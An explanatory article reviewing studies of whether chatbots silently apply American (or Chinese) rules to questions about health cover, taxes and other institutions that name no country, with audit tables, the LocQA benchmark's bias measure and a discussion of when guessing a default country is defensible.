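# Do language models apply one country's institutions to questions about other political systems?

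## What does it mean to assume another country's institutions?

People now commonly use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to look things up. *WildSEEK*, a study of real messages to chatbots, found that requests for information make up about 40 per cent of what users type (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). Some of those requests concern visas, insurance claims or social policy, where the right answer to a question such as "What happens to my health cover if I lose my job?" depends on the country.

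In the United States, people who lose a job usually lose the health insurance that came with it. *People with coverage through a job*, a guide on the government site HealthCare.gov, describes two main options. They can buy a plan on the Health Insurance Marketplace if they apply within 60 days, a limit also given in KFF's *Employer-Sponsored Health Coverage and the Marketplace* (2025). Depending on their income, they may get a subsidy or Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, through the same application. They can also stay on the employer's plan under a scheme called COBRA, usually for 18 months, but they normally pay the full premium.

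In the United Kingdom, by contrast, losing a job has little effect on health coverage. Most National Health Service care is free to anyone "ordinarily resident" in the country, and according to the NHS's *Moving to England from outside the European Economic Area (EEA)*, that status does not depend on nationality, taxes or National Insurance contributions. A migrant can lose free hospital treatment if the Home Office cuts a visa short, but that depends on the visa rather than the job. Germany requires people to have health insurance whether or not they have a job. SBK, one of the statutory insurers, tells members that they stay insured automatically while they draw unemployment benefit, and that the Federal Employment Agency pays their contributions. Members who draw no benefit can join a relative's insurance for free or pay to continue as voluntary members.

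Which of these answers is right depends on the jurisdiction, meaning the country, region or locality whose rules apply. The question is underspecified because it doesn't name one. The word "cover" is a weak location cue, a word that hints at the country without naming it, since an American would more likely write "coverage". "Council tax" would be a much stronger cue.

### Three forms of the problem

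Suppose a model answers the question with COBRA and the 60-day limit and never mentions the United States. It has silently applied a default country, the country whose rules a model uses when the question names none. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, give the example of a user who types only "unemployment insurance and its coverage". A response can address the missing country by asking which one the user means or by covering several. A response that describes only American unemployment insurance fails a reader in Germany, and its fluent wording gives that reader no warning. Ceron and colleagues graded chatbot answers by nearly the same standard, failing those that defaulted to American framing, laws, institutions or norms when the query did not explicitly indicate a jurisdiction. Similar audits have found that the default for questions in English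 is most often American.

An answer can assume one country's institutions without naming the country. Under Wang and Suresh's coding rules, an answer counts as American if it mentions the IRS, the American tax agency. Such an answer lacks a scope statement, a sentence identifying which country's rules it describes. Adding "These are the rules in the United States" would keep the answer from misleading a British reader, though it wouldn't explain the British rules.

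A wrong-country error is harder to excuse, because the question named the relevant country or made it clear, and the answer still applied another country's rules. For example, someone asks, "I live in Leeds. What happens to my health cover if I lose my job?" and the model describes the US law COBRA. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested for such errors by putting the country before the question ("Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?") and counting how many of the wrong answers were correct for the United States.

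Outside a test, it can be hard to tell a wrong-country error from a silent default. Wang and Suresh cite a 2026 trade report about accountants in Canada who had to correct AI-generated guidance that applied American tax rules to Canadian taxpayers. They also cite a guide to British employment disputes, which describes chatbots that apply foreign law and miss tribunal deadlines. Both are anecdotes, and neither establishes whether the users had told the chatbot where they were. One of Mor-Lan and colleagues' examples is also hard to classify. A model was asked "Quand la constitution a-t-elle été signée?" (when was the constitution signed?) and answered 17 September 1787, the date of the American constitution. French is an official language of 29 countries, so the question does not identify the country, but it almost rules out the United States.

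A borrowed concept is an idea from one country's politics that someone uses to describe or judge a system it does not fit. This kind of assumption is subtler, because every fact in the answer may be correct. Political scientists have long worried about it. In *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, Sartori (1970) described the "travelling problem" that arose when scholars applied vocabulary developed on Western cases to the rest of the world. The easy response was to loosen each term until it covered the new cases, which made it less informative about each country. Sartori named this conceptual stretching.

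*Comparing and Miscomparing* (Sartori, 1991) gives the example of an article on "coalition government in the United States". Elsewhere, the phrase refers to parliamentary systems, where a parliament votes a government into office and keeps it there, and where more than one party makes up that government. None of this is true of the United States. The mistake here was to apply a parliamentary term to the United States, which shows that American ideas are not the only ones misapplied to other countries. Sartori attributed the mistake to parochialism, by which he meant studying one country while ignoring the categories that comparison has established.

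A chatbot might call Germany's health coverage for unemployed people "Germany's Medicaid". It could be right about who pays, who qualifies and for how long, but the label suggests a separate programme for people with low incomes, when unemployed Germans remain in the same statutory insurance as before. Checking facts one at a time would not catch this. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026), a paper on how models describe ethnic communities that live across borders, makes the general point that two answers can share the same facts and differ in framing. One answer might be organised around what the community has in common on both sides of a border, and another around a single state's administrative boundaries.

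Comparing countries does not always mean borrowing a concept from one of them. Sartori accepted that Western scholars could hardly do without their existing vocabulary, and thought comparison needed concepts that apply everywhere and can be checked against cases. A sensible test is whether the features that define a term in its home country are also present in the country it is applied to.

### Ignorance, opinion and favouritism

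Three other faults can produce similar-looking answers, and each needs a different test.

Ignorance is the easiest explanation to separate from the others. A model that describes COBRA to someone in Leeds may have no usable information about the NHS, or it may have the information and fail to select it. Asking again with the country named shows which. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answered orange, although pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green. They call the difference in performance with and without stated context the explicit–implicit localization gap. They measured it on questions about names, cities and customs by adding a line such as "I live in" followed by the country.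 The gap exceeded 10 percentage points in most of the models they tested, and the largest was 68 points, for a small multilingual model working in Bengali.

That worst figure could also reflect a model's poor Bengali, because the measure compares an English question that states the context with a translated question that does not. The inference still holds for the pumpkin example, where one model gave both answers, but a single answer is weaker evidence. Mor-Lan and colleagues point out that the legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may be applying either country's law.

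Models' opinions have been studied extensively, but they are a separate matter from the institutions models assume. Wang and Suresh cite earlier surveys in which models' default answers to opinion questions came closest to views common in the United States and parts of Western Europe. Such surveys measure which views a model endorses, not which country's rules it will apply to a tax return. A chatbot could argue for American-style private insurance and still describe the NHS correctly, or express Scandinavian views on welfare while sending a Dane to the US health insurance Marketplace. Opinions and assumed institutions are most closely linked when a model borrows a concept from another country, since a term like "Medicaid" can imply a judgement.

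Favouritism means treating leaders, policies or interests more kindly because of the country they belong to. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) held a policy's content fixed and changed which state or bloc endorsed it, and the models' evaluations shifted with the endorser. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) had models from seven laboratories choose sides in paired scenarios covering 28 pairs of countries, and compared each model before and after the later stages of training. In six of the seven cases, those stages moved the model's preferences in the direction associated with its developer's country or region.

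However, *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026), which used United Nations voting data, rightly cautions against inferring a model's loyalties from its developer's country. The two findings are compatible, because a model can move towards its developer's country and still end up some distance from it. The country whose institutions a model assumes can also differ from the country it favours. In Wang and Suresh's audit, Chinese-developed models answering questions in English applied American rules more often than Chinese rules, which national loyalty does not explain well.

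### How a model reaches the user

A model's answers are shaped in several stages, any of which might introduce or remove a default. Developers first train a model to continue text, using an enormous collection taken largely from the web, called the pretraining text. The resulting base model may answer a question or may continue with more questions. Developers then use instruction tuning, which is further training on example conversations and people's judgements of answers, to make the model follow requests and answer helpfully. Researchers often call everything after the first stage "post-training". The company that deploys the model usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user normally does not see. It may only tell the model to be helpful and concise, or it may name the country the product serves. Some products also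 let the model search the web, although Ceron and colleagues found that search did not reduce American framing overall. The model cannot detect where a user is, so it has this information only if the user mentions it or the product passes it on, for example from an account setting or an internet address. A chatbot app and a researcher's direct connection to the same model may therefore give different answers to the same question. Wang and Suresh note that even a direct connection may carry hidden instructions from the provider, so their results describe the deployed service rather than the model alone.

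### The case for guessing

There is a reasonable argument that a default does no harm. People leave out what seems obvious to them, as Mor-Lan and colleagues explain using the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation, and whoever answers has to fill in the rest. If a model has no information about location and most people asking in English are American, the American answer will be right more often than any other single answer. Refusing to guess also has drawbacks. In Veselovsky and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o without cultural context declined 64 per cent of the questions about cities and 32 per cent of those about names. Few people would tolerate that from a chatbot for long. Wang and Suresh, who want models to ask more often, concede that constant requests for clarification are a burden, perhaps most of all for newcomers who do not yet know the local terms.

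A model can assume that a user lives in the country with the most askers, or it can ask. Let *p* be the share of askers who live in that country, *L* the harm to a user of relying on another country's rules, and *k* the burden of answering a clarifying question, measured on the same scale. Guessing does (1 − *p*)*L* of harm on average, so it is better than asking only when (1 − *p*)*L* is smaller than *k*. Suppose *L* is ten times *k*. If 95 per cent of askers are American, the average harm from guessing is half the burden of asking. If 60 per cent are, it is four times the burden. *L* is close to zero for a question about the colour of a pumpkin, but it could be large for one about a 60-day insurance deadline.

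But a model can also guess a country and say which one it assumed. The statement takes a few seconds to read and lets readers who meant another country ask again. This keeps nearly all the convenience of guessing and removes much of the harm. So the argument is a decent defence of having a default country but a weak defence of leaving it unstated. It doesn't justify wrong-country errors, where nobody needed to guess, or borrowed concepts, which can appear in an answer about the right country.

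The most direct test of whether models guess sensibly would compare the countries they assume with the locations of the people who ask underspecified questions in each language. Those people may not be typical of all users, because some users name the country, like the person in Ceron and colleagues' collection who wanted to calculate VAT in the Philippines. If people outside the United States have learned to do this more often than Americans, the remaining questions will come disproportionately from Americans, and assuming the United States will look more sensible than it would if all users were counted.

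The argument would also be stronger if models responded to cues, and there is some evidence that they do. When Veselovsky and colleagues put a single local word, such as a dish, a city or a currency, before a question, the gap shrank dramatically. Population supports the argument less strongly. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that among countries that share a language, the larger ones tend to be over-represented in models' answers. The relationship is roughly logarithmic, so a country with ten times the people gets only a modest boost, well short of its share of speakers. Population is also only a rough measure of how many people use chatbots.

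American answers to questions in languages that few Americans use would count heavily against the argument, and Mor-Lan and colleagues report more of these than coincidental overlap can explain. For example, a model that assumed a French question came from the largest group of French speakers would not answer with 1787, the year the US Constitution was drafted. Language can also be a misleading guide to the country a user means. A Chinese student in Germany who asks in Chinese about unemployment insurance needs the German rules, but a model that guesses from language will probably give China's.

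The argument depends on whether users notice the mistake. Wang and Suresh measured only what models wrote, and they leave reliance and harm to later studies. Someone who has lived in Leeds for forty years will see the word "COBRA" and realise that something is wrong, but someone who arrived last spring may start looking for a COBRA form.

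## Which country do models assume when a question names none?

Wang and Suresh made the most direct measurement so far. They asked seven models about public rules and services in English and Mandarin Chinese, without mentioning a country, and recorded whose rules each answer used. Among answers that settled on one country, those in English usually used the rules of the United States, and those in Chinese nearly always used China's. How often the models settled on one country varied greatly with their instructions, so quoting a single figure from the audit alone could mislead.

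### How the audit worked

Wang and Suresh drew their topics from collections of legal questions and international documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They removed every country, statute and agency name and reduced each topic to a short noun phrase. The 60 prompts include "Tax filing and payment procedures", "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Public housing assistance for low-income residents". A bilingual researcher wrote the English and Chinese versions and checked that each pair meant the same thing.

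Four of the models came from American developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B). Each model answered all 60 prompts in both languages under three conditions, for a total of 2,520 answers. In the first condition, the researchers sent no system prompt. In the second, the system prompt told the model to be a helpful assistant and to answer directly and concisely. In the third, the system prompt included the instruction "Give only one answer: state your single best response." Neither system prompt gave a location.

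One bilingual annotator read and labelled all 2,520 answers. An answer that relied on a single country's rules got "US", "China" or "Other", whether it named the country or only mentioned its agencies and laws. An answer that named several countries without favouring one got "Multiple", and an answer that stayed with general principles got "Generic". "None" covered refusals and off-topic replies, which were rare. For example, an answer about income tax counted as "US" if it gave the American federal tax brackets, "Multiple" if it gave both American and Chinese brackets, and "Generic" if it explained that most countries tax higher incomes at higher rates.

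To check the labels, a second person coded 150 of the answers independently and agreed with the annotator on 125 of them, or 83.3 per cent. Two people will sometimes agree by luck, so Wang and Suresh also report Cohen's kappa, which discounts lucky agreement:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the coders agreed and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa for the six labels was 0.78, which researchers usually call substantial agreement.

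Kappa was lower, at 0.72, for whether an answer relied on a single country. About half of all the answers did, so the coders would agree about half the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.72 means they agreed on roughly 129 of 150 answers. The other 21 answers account for most of the 25 disagreements in total, and the coders rarely disagreed about which country an answer had used. The audit's figures for how often models commit to a country are therefore less reliable than its figures for which country they pick.

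The annotators did not know which model had written an answer, but they could see its language, so an annotator who expected Chinese answers to describe China might have interpreted a vague answer that way. With 83 per cent agreement, this bias could shift the results by a few points, but hardly by the 40 or more that separate the two languages in some conditions.

### What the models answered

The table gives the percentage of answers in each main category. It leaves out answers that relied on another single country, which were rare except in one condition.

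| System prompt | Developers | English: US rules | English: several countries | English: general | Chinese: China's rules | Chinese: several countries | Chinese: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | American | 29.2 | 35.0 | 34.6 | 42.9 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
| None | Chinese | 16.1 | 61.1 | 13.3 | 61.7 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| Helpful and concise | American | 30.0 | 29.2 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 7.9 | 46.2 |
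| Helpful and concise | Chinese | 18.9 | 26.7 | 52.2 | 46.1 | 11.7 | 40.0 |
| One answer only | American | 69.6 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
| One answer only | Chinese | 81.1 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 46.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

With no system prompt, the American-developed models applied American rules to 29.2 per cent of the English prompts. Nearly all their other answers either compared countries or stayed general. The Chinese-developed models applied American rules less often and compared countries in most of their answers. These results are better than the trade report about Canadian accountants correcting AI-generated tax guidance would suggest.

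The default was stronger in Chinese than in English. Across all seven models with no system prompt, 51.0 per cent of answers to Chinese prompts used China's rules, while 23.6 per cent of answers to English prompts used American ones. The American-developed models compared countries in about a third of their English answers but in only 7.5 per cent of their Chinese answers. A Chinese speaker in Canada would therefore have been more likely than an English speaker there to get a single foreign country's rules.

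Asking for a helpful, concise answer changed little for the American-developed models. In English, the Chinese-developed models compared countries far less often, down from 61.1 to 26.7 per cent, and gave general answers instead, probably because describing several countries takes more room than making one general statement.

The instruction to give only one answer had a much larger effect, almost all of it in English. The American share of English answers rose from 23.6 to 74.5 per cent, while China's share of Chinese answers barely changed, from 51.0 to 53.3 per cent. Among the Chinese-developed models, China's share of Chinese answers fell from 61.7 to 46.1 per cent, and general answers rose from 17.8 to 47.2 per cent. Wang and Suresh describe the instruction as pressure to commit to one jurisdiction. That fits the English results, but in Chinese the models often seem to have followed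 the instruction by giving a single general answer.

This was also the condition in which third countries appeared. The American-developed models based 21.2 per cent of their English answers on a single jurisdiction other than the United States or China, a category in which Wang and Suresh include the United Kingdom, India and the European Union. Some of the topics probably encouraged this. The United States has no value-added tax, so a model that must give one answer about "Value-added tax or consumption tax systems" may well base it on another jurisdiction. The European Union's data protection law is an obvious basis for an answer about "Personal data protection rules".

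### Why forcing an answer changes the question

An American answer requires a model to commit to one country and then to choose the United States. The share of American answers is therefore a product:

P(US) = P(one country) × P(US | one country)

With no system prompt, the American-developed models answering in English committed to a country 30.4 per cent of the time and chose the United States in 95.9 per cent of those cases, for an overall American share of 29.2 per cent. When instructed to give one answer, they committed three times as often, at 91.7 per cent. Their choice of country became a little more varied, with 75.9 per cent of commitments going to the United States, but the overall American share still rose to 69.6 per cent. In the Chinese-developed models, both rates rose, increasing the American share from 16.1 to 81.1 per cent.

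The 29.2 per cent figure is an estimate of how often a user who gives these models no further instructions would get an answer based on American rules. The 74.5 per cent figure is how often the models turn to American rules when an instruction makes them pick a country. It does not mean that chatbots treat three-quarters of their English-speaking users as Americans. It is also weak evidence of bad judgement, because the instruction discourages the two most careful responses, comparing countries and asking the user.

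The higher figure still matters to anyone building a product, because a voice assistant or customer service bot may well be instructed to give one short answer. If a company tested a model without that instruction and then added it, the share of American answers could more than double, even with the same model and questions.

Neither figure measures how often models assume a country without saying so, because Wang and Suresh label an American answer "US" whether or not it says which country it covers. The rate of American answers that don't say so could be well below 29.2 per cent. Ceron and colleagues, by contrast, accept an American answer if it prominently says that it is American. Wang and Suresh recommend that models ask which country the user means, but their labels have no category for this, so the audit does not show how often models did it.

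The coding may also err in the other direction, by missing American assumptions in general answers. Suppose a model explains that employers pay for unemployment insurance through a payroll tax. Most American states fund it that way, but in Germany workers pay half. A coder could reasonably label the answer "Generic" because it names no country, law or agency.

### The language of the question and the developer's country

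Wang and Suresh also report how often each model used the rules of its own developer's country, averaged over the three conditions.

| Model | Developer's country | Used that country's rules in English (%) | Used that country's rules in Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | United States | 43.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | United States | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | United States | 53.9 | 0.6 |
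| Llama 3.1 8B | United States | 49.4 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | China | 6.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | China | 0.0 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | China | 3.3 | 68.3 |

Every model used its home country's rules regularly in one language and hardly ever in the other, so the two columns differ in a way they wouldn't if models simply favoured the country that built them. GPT-5.4 never applied American rules to a Chinese prompt, and Qwen3 8B never applied Chinese rules to an English one.

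In English, American-developed models used American rules in 42.9 per cent of answers on average, and Chinese-developed models did so in 38.7 per cent. In Chinese, they used China's rules in 48.8 and 51.3 per cent of answers respectively. Changing the language moved these figures by between 36 and 48 percentage points, while changing the developer's country moved them by fewer than five.

These averages understate how much the developer mattered within each condition. With no system prompt, the Chinese-developed models used China's rules 19 points more often than the American-developed models in Chinese, and American rules 13 points less often in English. Both differences reversed when the models had to give one answer, so they largely cancel out in the average. With only three or four models in a group, such differences may reflect one or two unusual models. The American-developed models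 differed from one another by up to 29 points in English, more than the two groups differed in any condition. The audit shows clearly that language matters more than the developer's country, but it leaves open whether the developer's country has a smaller effect of its own.

The effect of language was consistent across the seven models tested. Under each of the three conditions, every model applied American rules more often in English than in Chinese, and China's rules more often in Chinese than in English. If language made no difference and each model were equally likely to differ in either direction, all seven would differ in the expected direction on a single comparison about once in 128 tries. Wang and Suresh also resampled the models and prompts 5,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. With no system prompt, the American share was 28.3 points higher in English than in Chinese for the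 American-developed models, with a 95 per cent interval from 17.1 to 40.4. For the Chinese-developed models, the difference was 15.0 points, with an interval from 5.6 to 24.4. These intervals deserve some caution, because resampling only three models gives little information about how others would behave.

### American institutions, Canadian values

A study of the free version of ChatGPT examined the same problem from a Canadian user's perspective. It used 72 prompts that named no country, covering ten areas of institutions and one of values. The researchers ran each prompt five times, for a total of 360 answers. They used ChatGPT as an ordinary visitor would, and the service sometimes switched between its free models. The results therefore describe a product that people use, but they can't be attributed to a single model.

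Answers to questions about institutions often described American laws, agencies and procedures without identifying them as American. Answers to questions about values were consistently communitarian and public-minded, in a way familiar to Canadians. The study argues that this combination makes the institutional error harder to notice, since a reader who finds the tone familiar may trust the details too. This is plausible but untested, because the experiment analysed the answers and not readers' reactions to them. Public-minded values are also familiar in many countries other than Canada.

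McIntyre (2026), in *The world’s leading AI models may be more Canadian than American*, reported a similar result from a survey of models' opinions by Transformer Lab, an AI company in Toronto. The company gave versions of GPT, Claude Opus, Grok, Llama and Qwen ten questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of public attitudes, choosing those on which Canadians and Americans differ most. The models answered as an American, as a Canadian and with no assigned identity. Overall, their answers were closer to Canadian opinion, except on religion and trust in other people, where they were closer to American opinion.

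The company's co-founder, Ali Asaria, called the Canadian lean conclusive, which is too strong a claim for a test of ten questions selected for their large national differences. Claude also refused every question unless it was assigned a nationality. A model's answers can be closer to Canada's than to those of the United States without being especially Canadian. The models would give the same result if they reflected educated people in wealthy Western countries, which Asaria offers as an alternative explanation.

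Even so, the survey makes it harder to explain references to American institutions as a side effect of American opinions. A Canadian company could find that a chatbot's views on immigration and trust in government match Canadian opinion, but the chatbot might still refer its customers to the IRS.

### Would real questions give the same result?

Wang and Suresh acknowledge that few people whose benefit payment is late would type "Oversight mechanisms for public agencies", and they present their prompts as a diagnostic test, not a sample of what people ask. A noun phrase reads like the title of an encyclopaedia article, which invites a general answer or one that covers several countries. "How long do I have to appeal?" calls for a number of days, which depends on a particular country's law. Real questions might therefore produce more single-country answers than these prompts did.

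On the other hand, real questions often contain more clues about the user's country. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that many conversations related to Australia depended on local knowledge of topics such as Australian Consumer Law, rental problems, local councils or the ATAR, Australia's university admissions ranking. A question that mentions the ATAR more or less identifies the user's country, but one about a refund may contain no clue. Because these differences have opposite effects, the audit's percentages are a poor guide to how often the problem occurs in everyday use.

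The prompts also contain a few location cues. The English prompts mention "labor unions", "antitrust", "criminal defense" and "public transportation", where a British writer would probably have put "trade unions", "competition law", "criminal defence" and "public transport". At least five of the 60 have American spelling or vocabulary, which could inflate the American share, but not by enough to explain it. With no system prompt, the four American-developed models gave 70 American answers in English. The wording of those five prompts could account for at most 20 of them, one per model for each prompt.

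The cues in the Chinese prompts are stronger. They use simplified characters, the standard form in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. One asks about *xingzheng fuyi* (administrative reconsideration), the name of a procedure in mainland Chinese law. Some of the preference for China's rules may therefore reflect a sensible reading of the text, and testing the prompts in traditional characters would help show how much.

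### Instructions the user cannot see

A provider can also supply a location without telling anyone. In *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked GPT-5.5 "What country am I in?" through the company's programming interface. The model answered that it did not know. When the developer made web search available without giving a location, the model answered that the user was probably in the United States, whether or not it had searched. OpenAI's server had inserted a sentence that gave the United States as the estimated location. An update to the opening post describes a setting that prevents this. Someone replied that the behaviour was expected and advised developers to set the location themselves. The developer reasonably objected that this did not help someone who did not know where the users were.

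An audit that switched on web search in this way would partly measure OpenAI's software. There is little sign that this happened to Wang and Suresh. An inserted American location should have pushed GPT-5.4 towards American rules in both languages, but the model gave no American answers in Chinese and had the lowest rate of American answers in English among the American-developed models. Wang and Suresh also ran Llama and the two Qwen models on their own machines, where no provider could add instructions, and found the same effect of language. Hidden instructions may have altered the rates for some of the other models, but they can't be the main explanation for the pattern.

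### Newer models and other languages

Published audits do not yet cover the models released in the second half of 2026. The closest recent test, by Ceron and colleagues, appeared in August. Wang and Suresh's audit of seven models does not clearly show that the problem fades as models improve. GPT-5.4 used American rules much less often than the small, older Llama model. But Qwen3.5 9B used China's rules for 68.3 per cent of Chinese prompts, up from 37.8 per cent for its predecessor, Qwen3 8B.

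Two languages are also too few to establish a general rule, and Chinese is an unusual choice because most of its speakers live in one country. A model that guesses the country from the language will usually guess China, but Spanish, French and Arabic don't point to a single country in this way. In this audit, models almost never applied American rules when answering Chinese prompts, but Mor-Lan and colleagues tested 12 languages and found that American norms often appeared in answers to non-English questions.

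## Does the American default persist in other languages?

American rules do appear in answers to questions in other languages, usually alongside the local rule and less often in place of it. An early study, *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023), found that OpenAI's GPT models often answered questions in other languages with material from English-speaking culture, GPT-4 most of all. *XLQA* (Roh, Ju and Lee, 2025) turned 3,000 English questions into a test in eight languages that allows for answers that differ from place to place. The fullest evidence on laws and institutions comes from LocQA, a test that Mor-Lan and colleagues built and gave to 32 models.

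Much of the apparent conflict between LocQA and the English and Chinese audit comes from the scoring. Wang and Suresh counted only answers that relied on the United States alone, while LocQA's main score counts any answer that includes the American value, even as one item in a list.

### How the questions stay ambiguous

LocQA has 44 short questions, such as "What is the legal drinking age?", "How many seats are there in the parliament?" and "When does the fiscal year start?" Sixteen bilingual annotators produced versions in 12 languages, including English. They then looked up the answers for each country with at least a million native speakers of the language. This gave 49 pairings of a language with a country, which Mor-Lan and colleagues call locales, and 44 × 49 = 2,156 reference answers. Spanish has 20 locales, English and French have seven each, and Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese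 have one each. A second annotator checked every translation and answer. The reference answer is "N/A" when a question has no answer in a locale, such as the name of the first president in a country that never had one.

A model gets 44 questions in 12 languages, or 528 prompts, and answers each prompt once, with no instructions or examples.

The translators had to avoid revealing the country. Israelis call their parliament the Knesset, for example, so the guidelines required the general Hebrew word for a parliament. If dialects used different words, translators chose the more official one or, if neither was more official, the one from the most populous relevant country. That last rule leaves a weak cue pointing to large countries, which matters for the regional results below.

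Some questions also carry American assumptions that a faithful translation preserves. "When was the constitution signed?" suits the American document of 1787 better than the French one of 1958, which voters approved in a referendum. "When was the declaration of independence signed?" and the question about fines for jaywalking rest on similar assumptions. If five of the 44 questions pushed every model to an American answer, they would add at most 11 percentage points to the American share, less than half the effect Mor-Lan and colleagues found.

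### Subtracting the coincidences

Counting American answers would overstate the problem, because countries often share a rule. In the published dataset, Google Research's *LocQA*, the first workday of the week is Monday in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, but Sunday in Israel. A model that says "Monday" in English has revealed nothing about which country it assumed. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore subtract the share of American values that coincidence would produce:

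US bias = observed share − expected share

The observed share is the proportion of questions for which the model's answer includes the American value. The expected share is the fraction of the language's countries that have the same answer as the United States, averaged over all the questions. This is how often a model would give the American value if it picked one of the language's countries at random and answered correctly for it. A score of zero means the model gives the American value no more often than this, and a positive score means it does so more often. The researchers calculate the score separately for each of the 11 languages other than English and average the results, so that Spanish, with its 20 countries, does not dominate.

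Suppose that only two countries spoke Spanish, Mexico and Spain, and that the test had four questions.

| Question | US value | Mexico | Spain | Expected | Model's answer, in Spanish | US value included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency number | 911 | 911 | 112 | 0.5 | 911 | 1 |
| Currency | Dollar | Peso | Euro | 0 | Pesos in Mexico, euros in Spain | 0 |
| First workday | Monday | Monday | Monday | 1 | Monday | 1 |
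| Telephone code | +1 | +52 | +34 | 0 | +52 in Mexico, +34 in Spain, +1 in the US | 1 |

The observed share is 3/4, or 0.75. The expected share is (0.5 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4, or 0.375. The US bias is the difference, 0.375. "Monday" contributes nothing to it, because everyone shares that answer. The telephone code contributes the most, and it would have contributed the same amount if the model had answered only "+1" instead of also giving both local codes correctly.

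### What the models answered

Across the 32 models, answers in languages other than English included the American value 50 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent expected from coincidence. The difference, an average US bias of 0.24, varied by model, from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which all now have successors.

A model can get a low US bias score by sensibly asking which country the user means, but also by going off topic, because either response may contain neither a local value nor the American one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which graded the responses, found neither value in 18.2 per cent of them. The rate varied from 5 to 51 per cent between models, and models that named more values tended to have higher US bias (r = 0.80). When Mor-Lan and colleagues left out the responses with neither value, the ranking of models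 stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

They also sorted the answers with American content into five kinds.

| Kind | Example | Share of responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: the American value appears beside the correct local one | A Korean question about the telephone code gets +82 for Korea, but also +1 and +81 | 17.5 |
| Selection: the model prefers a value that fits the United States and only some of the language's countries | A Spanish question about the emergency number gets 911, which is right in Mexico and wrong in Spain | 8.7 |
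| Erasure: the American value replaces the local one | The French question about the constitution gets 1787 | 6.5 |
| Framing: the model explains the local answer by contrast with the United States or English | A Spanish question about verb forms gets a comparison with English | 1.4 |
| Valid overlap: the American value is also the local one | An Indonesian question about the drinking age gets 21 | About 16 |

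The last figure is estimated by subtracting the other four from 50 per cent. Selection and valid overlap, the two kinds in which the American value is correct for at least some speakers of the language, make up about 25 per cent of responses, close to the 26 per cent expected from coincidence. Intrusion, erasure and framing also make up about 25 per cent, close to the excess of 24 points. On this rough accounting, about 70 per cent of the excess comes from adding American values to a correct local answer, and about a quarter comes from replacing local rules.

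About one response in 15 gave only the American value when it should have given the local one. Including selection, which misleads some users but not others, raises the figure to about one in seven. Both figures are much lower than 50 per cent, but they cover the responses that could lead someone to act on the wrong rule.

The breakdown into five kinds is less certain than the overall score. A manual check of 80 judgements agreed with the model judge 92 per cent of the time, so the judge's errors were about as common as erasure. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, ranked the models almost identically to the first on US bias (r = 0.99) but less similarly on framing (r = 0.85).

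### Which subjects attract American answers

The bias was highest for questions about state and country, which include those on parliaments, elections, currencies and emergency numbers. The last column of the table below is calculated from the published figures. It divides each score by its maximum possible value, 1 minus the expected share, as Cohen's kappa does.

| Subject | US value included (%) | Expected (%) | US bias | US bias as a share of its maximum |
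|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and country | 40.6 | 10.3 | 0.304 | 0.34 |
| Language | 68.8 | 45.5 | 0.233 | 0.43 |
| Holidays and calendar | 66.6 | 47.2 | 0.195 | 0.37 |
| Leisure and culture | 38.2 | 31.1 | 0.071 | 0.10 |
| Law | 58.9 | 53.8 | 0.052 | 0.11 |

After the adjustment, language questions show the most bias, but state and country questions still show about three times as much as law or leisure questions. The lower bias for law does not show that models handle foreign law well. The law group has only three questions, about jaywalking, paid holidays and pepper spray, and two of them call for a yes or no, so American and local answers often coincide. Many other legal rules, including the drinking age, parental leave, compulsory schooling and the minimum age for a driving licence, are in the state and country group, which had the most bias before the adjustment.

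### Longer lists or a stronger preference?

Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared about a dozen base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They put three solved examples before each question to show the format. The examples concerned arithmetic, the largest ocean and the planet nearest the Sun, so they didn't hint at any country. In every model family, the tuned version had a higher US bias than its base version. Larger models also had a higher bias than smaller ones.

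Instruction-tuned models also listed more answers, and the models whose lists grew most showed the largest rise in US bias, with a correlation of 0.95. The researchers argue that instruction tuning rewards helpful, inclusive answers, so models cover more countries and tend to include the United States.

The correlation between list length and US bias is partly built into the measurements. The researchers counted every value that was valid in some country, including the American one, so adding "+1" to an answer both lengthens the list and raises the US bias. A count that left out American values would be a fairer test of whether longer lists lead models to include them.

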